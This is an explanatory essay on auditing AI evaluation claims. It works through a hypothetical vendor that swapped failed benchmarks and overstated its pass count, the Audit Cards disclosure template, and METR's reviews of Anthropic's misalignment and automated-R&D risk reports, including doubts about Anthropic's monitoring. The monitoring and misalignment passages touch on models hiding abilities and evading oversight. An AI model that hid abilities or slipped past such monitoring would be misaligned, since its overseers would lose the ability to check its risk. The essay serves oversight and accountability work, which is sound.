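Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark in their collection had a result from only one party. Where several organizations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. An auditor whose rerun differs from the record should therefore compare the two protocols first.

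The auditor also recalculates the uncertainty from its own count. For 181 passes, the 95% Wilson interval is 85.6–93.8%, and it would be wider if several problems came from the same client's accounts.

Finally, the auditor compares each claim with what the developer measured. The logs support the declared claim that the model would solve at least 180 of the 200 problems in one run. They don't support advertising "92% accuracy on your books" on a sales page, or selling the model for payroll, where the developer's own exploratory test gave 62%. The International Network's 2026 best-practice document leaves interpretation out of scope, so the auditor should state the criteria it used for this step.

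### A record of 47 passes out of 50

Suppose a larger company sells a model for whole accounts departments, mainly to match customers' payments to invoices. It declares 50 benchmarks, each with 200 items and a pass mark of 90%, and announces that the model passed 47 of them (94%). The auditor sorts the 50 benchmarks as follows.

| Group | Number | What the auditor can say |
|---|---|---|
| Clear passes | 35 | The model passed. |
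| Passes within the margin of error | 4 | The model passed this time, but its true rate may be below 90%. |
| Passes on saturated benchmarks | 6 | The model passed, but so do its rivals. |
| Tests replaced after the results | 2 | The model failed the declared tests and passed the replacements. |
| Failure on the main use | 1 | The model failed at the job that most customers buy it for. |
| Other failures | 2 | The model failed. |

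The two replaced tests covered sales tax and expense claims. The model scored 84% and 87% on them, so the company substituted two other benchmarks, which the model passed. The company says the original answer keys contained errors, and the auditor can check this. Even if it's right, a test chosen after a failure can't replace the declared one, so the record on the declared benchmarks is 45 passes and 5 failures, a pass rate of 90%. If the company had deleted the original results, the auditor could say only that the model passed 45 tests and that two results are missing.

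The four narrow passes stay in the count because the company declared that the score alone would decide. The model solved 182 problems on each of them. If its true rate on each was 91%, it would pass any one of them again about 74% of the time, but all four only about 30% of the time. A second run of the whole set could easily give 43 or 44 passes.

The six passes on saturated benchmarks also stay in the count, though they are no evidence that the model is better than its rivals. It would also be misleading to subtract these six, the four narrow passes and the two replacements and report that the model passed only 35 of 50, because that would treat easy and narrow passes as failures.

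The failure on payment matching matters more to most customers than any of these adjustments. The model solved 158 of the 200 problems (79%), and the interval of 73–84% is well below the pass mark, so bad luck is not a plausible explanation. The headline figure of 94% gives this failure the same weight as a failure to format dates correctly.

The auditor can't conclude that the model passed overall, because the company never declared how many of the 50 it had to pass. The auditor also can't conclude that the company meant to mislead anyone, because the logs show when it replaced the two tests but don't establish its motive. The 45 passes don't show that the model is fit for a particular customer's work unless the benchmarks resemble that work and their pass marks suit it.

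### What Audit Cards add

Customers also need to know about the audit itself. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) drew on 25 earlier papers to propose a template with six kinds of context. For each kind, auditors should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. The researchers then scored 20 published evaluation reports on leading models, using a scale from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive).

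| Kind of context | What to report | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor identity | Expertise and background | 0.75 |
| Scope | What the audit covers and why, what would make it obsolete, and whether anyone will repeat it | 1.25 |
| Method | The procedure and how to interpret the scores | 1.15 |
| Access and resources | Access to the model, and the time, computing and money available | 0.35 |
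| Integrity | How the auditor was chosen and paid | 0.15 |
| Review and communication | Independent review, corrections, definitions and a plain summary | 1.10 |

Only three of the 20 reports covered the selection of auditors, conflicts of interest or contracts, and those mostly described the people recruited for human baselines. Seven described the auditors' access or resources, and none stated what would make its findings obsolete.

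In many of the 20 reports, developers evaluated their own models, so readers at least know who did the work and paid for it. The omission is worse in a report from outside evaluators, because its value depends on their independence. Seven of the reports came from outside evaluators such as METR and the UK's AI Safety Institute, and all seven scored zero for integrity.

The reports date from October 2023 to February 2025, so practice may have improved since. The scores measure only disclosure, so a report could earn full marks for review if the auditor disclosed that nobody had reviewed it and justified that decision. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that readers still can't easily verify what an auditor discloses.

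### A model statement of findings

An auditor could fit its findings on the 50 benchmarks, together with this context, on about one page:

> The auditor compared the company's announcement that build 5.2 passed 47 of 50 declared benchmarks with the registered declaration and the run logs. The announcement is inaccurate, because the model passed 45 and failed five. One failure was on payment matching, the product's main use, where the model solved 158 of 200 problems (79%) against a pass mark of 90%. The company replaced two declared tests after the model had failed them, and the auditor did not count the model's passes on the replacements. Four of the 45 passes are so narrow that the model's success rate on similar problems may be below 90%. Six are on benchmarks that no longer separate the leading models, so they do not support a claim that this model is better than its competitors. The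 auditor read every transcript from the four narrow passes and 20 from each of the other tests, reran ten items per test, and found no further errors that would change a result. It did not assess whether the benchmarks represent customers' work. The company chose the auditor and paid a fixed fee that did not depend on the findings. The auditor has two accountants and one machine learning engineer, and no other business with the company. It had the logs, the test items and build 5.2 for 15 working days, but it could not check for contamination because it had no access to the training data. The company could remove confidential details from this statement but could not change its findings, and it removed nothing. The findings apply to build 5.2 under the declared protocol and lapse if the company changes the weights, prompt or tools. Readers can send corrections to the auditor, which will publish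 them.

The auditor writes "It found no further errors" because the samples can't show that there were none. The statement also keeps the count separate from the auditor's doubts about what it means, so a customer who disagrees about saturation can still use the figure of 45.

An auditor can doubt the evidence for a claim without thinking the claim is false. In its May review of an Anthropic report on automated research, METR (2026) wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." In March, METR (2026) sorted its findings on another Anthropic report into the adequacy of the information, the rigor of the analysis and points of disagreement. It also reviewed two versions of that report separately and listed the differences between its reviews. An auditor should do the same if a developer corrects its announcement during the audit, so that readers can tell which version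 the findings describe.

### METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic

An auditor can accept a conclusion but reject the argument for it, as happened with Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. Among other dangers, the report assessed whether Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims that nobody intended. Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that expected harm from known misalignment is low.

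This kind of record is much less precise than a pass count. No log can show whether expected harm is "low", so the reviewers had to judge the reasoning.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work for METR as relatively lightweight. They based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing. METR reports that it changed some wording after Anthropic's comments but did not change its conclusions.

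Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July 2026. They agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. That reason will weaken as models become more capable, so the finding will soon be out of date even if nothing else changes.

Jurkovic and colleagues nevertheless called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. From examples in the internal version that Anthropic had left out of the public one, they also came to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, which an outsider could not have found from the published report alone.

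The access was narrower than what METR had received a year earlier. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts, the results of an internal review and written answers to questions, and allowed interviews with staff. Reviewers who see only a finished report can check whether its argument is coherent, but they can't easily find evidence its writers overlooked.

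### Access and redaction

Five days before that review appeared, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. This arrangement did not apply to the review. Six METR staff members now work at Anthropic with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

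The first results under high access came out on November 5. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the danger that AI systems could speed up AI research beyond anyone's control. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought these models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

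The greater access made less difference to what the public could check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because rival developers could use the confidential details to speed up their own work. METR could disclose that it had relied on redacted evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In the October review, by contrast, METR had seen little but could publish everything it wrote.

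Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Readers can then judge the evaluators as well as the company, and the company gains less by hiring a friendly evaluator. Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, also warns that AI companies' current safety claims are too imprecise for anyone to verify cleanly. A declared benchmark largely avoids this problem because its claim and pass mark are specific enough to check.

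Developers have good reasons for secrecy. Anthropic points out that some safety information could help malicious actors and that details of its computing and training are commercially sensitive. Publishing a benchmark's items can also ruin it as a test. Redactions are less of an obstacle for a pass record than for a risk report, because an auditor can publish "45 of 50" and the reasons for each adjustment without revealing any items. If a redaction hides evidence that affected a finding, the statement should at least identify the finding and describe the kind of evidence.

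### Payment, independence and cost

Anthropic's conditions for an evaluator's independence include holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. Its partnership with the consulting company Accenture shows how hard this is to arrange. Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it, although it thinks pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report.

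An auditor paid by the developer has a reason to keep the developer happy, particularly if the auditor hopes for another contract. A fixed fee, agreed before the audit and due whatever the result, removes the most direct incentive but not the hope of repeat business. It would help if someone other than the developer chose the auditor.

Auditors can have social as well as financial ties to the companies they check. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to withdraw. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff for the job and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

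METR's reviews are some evidence against the first objection, because an evaluator unwilling to offend Anthropic would probably not have called Anthropic's report far from adequate. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic grants access voluntarily and can end it. Nobody knows what would happen if a finding threatened an important release. A law that required access, or a contract that the developer couldn't cancel during an audit, would give the auditor more protection.

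An auditor needs skill as well as independence and access. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, makes this point in EconoTimes' report, which also lists expertise and repeatable tests as important. For the 50 accounting benchmarks, the auditor needs accountants who can recognize a wrong answer key and engineers who can read the logs.

Checking a single benchmark need not be expensive, but cost is a fair concern for small developers. Staufer and colleagues accept that fuller reporting takes time that auditors often lack, and several of the ten experts they interviewed described tension between careful evaluation and companies' release schedules. The auditor of the bookkeeping record, however, could read 83 transcripts in about seven hours at five minutes each, and rerunning 50 problems would cost little. Most of the expense is likely to come from missing logs and undocumented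 exclusions, which the developer can avoid by keeping good records from the start. Several small developers could also pay into a common fund and let an accountants' association choose the auditor, which would spread the cost and weaken each developer's influence over the auditor.
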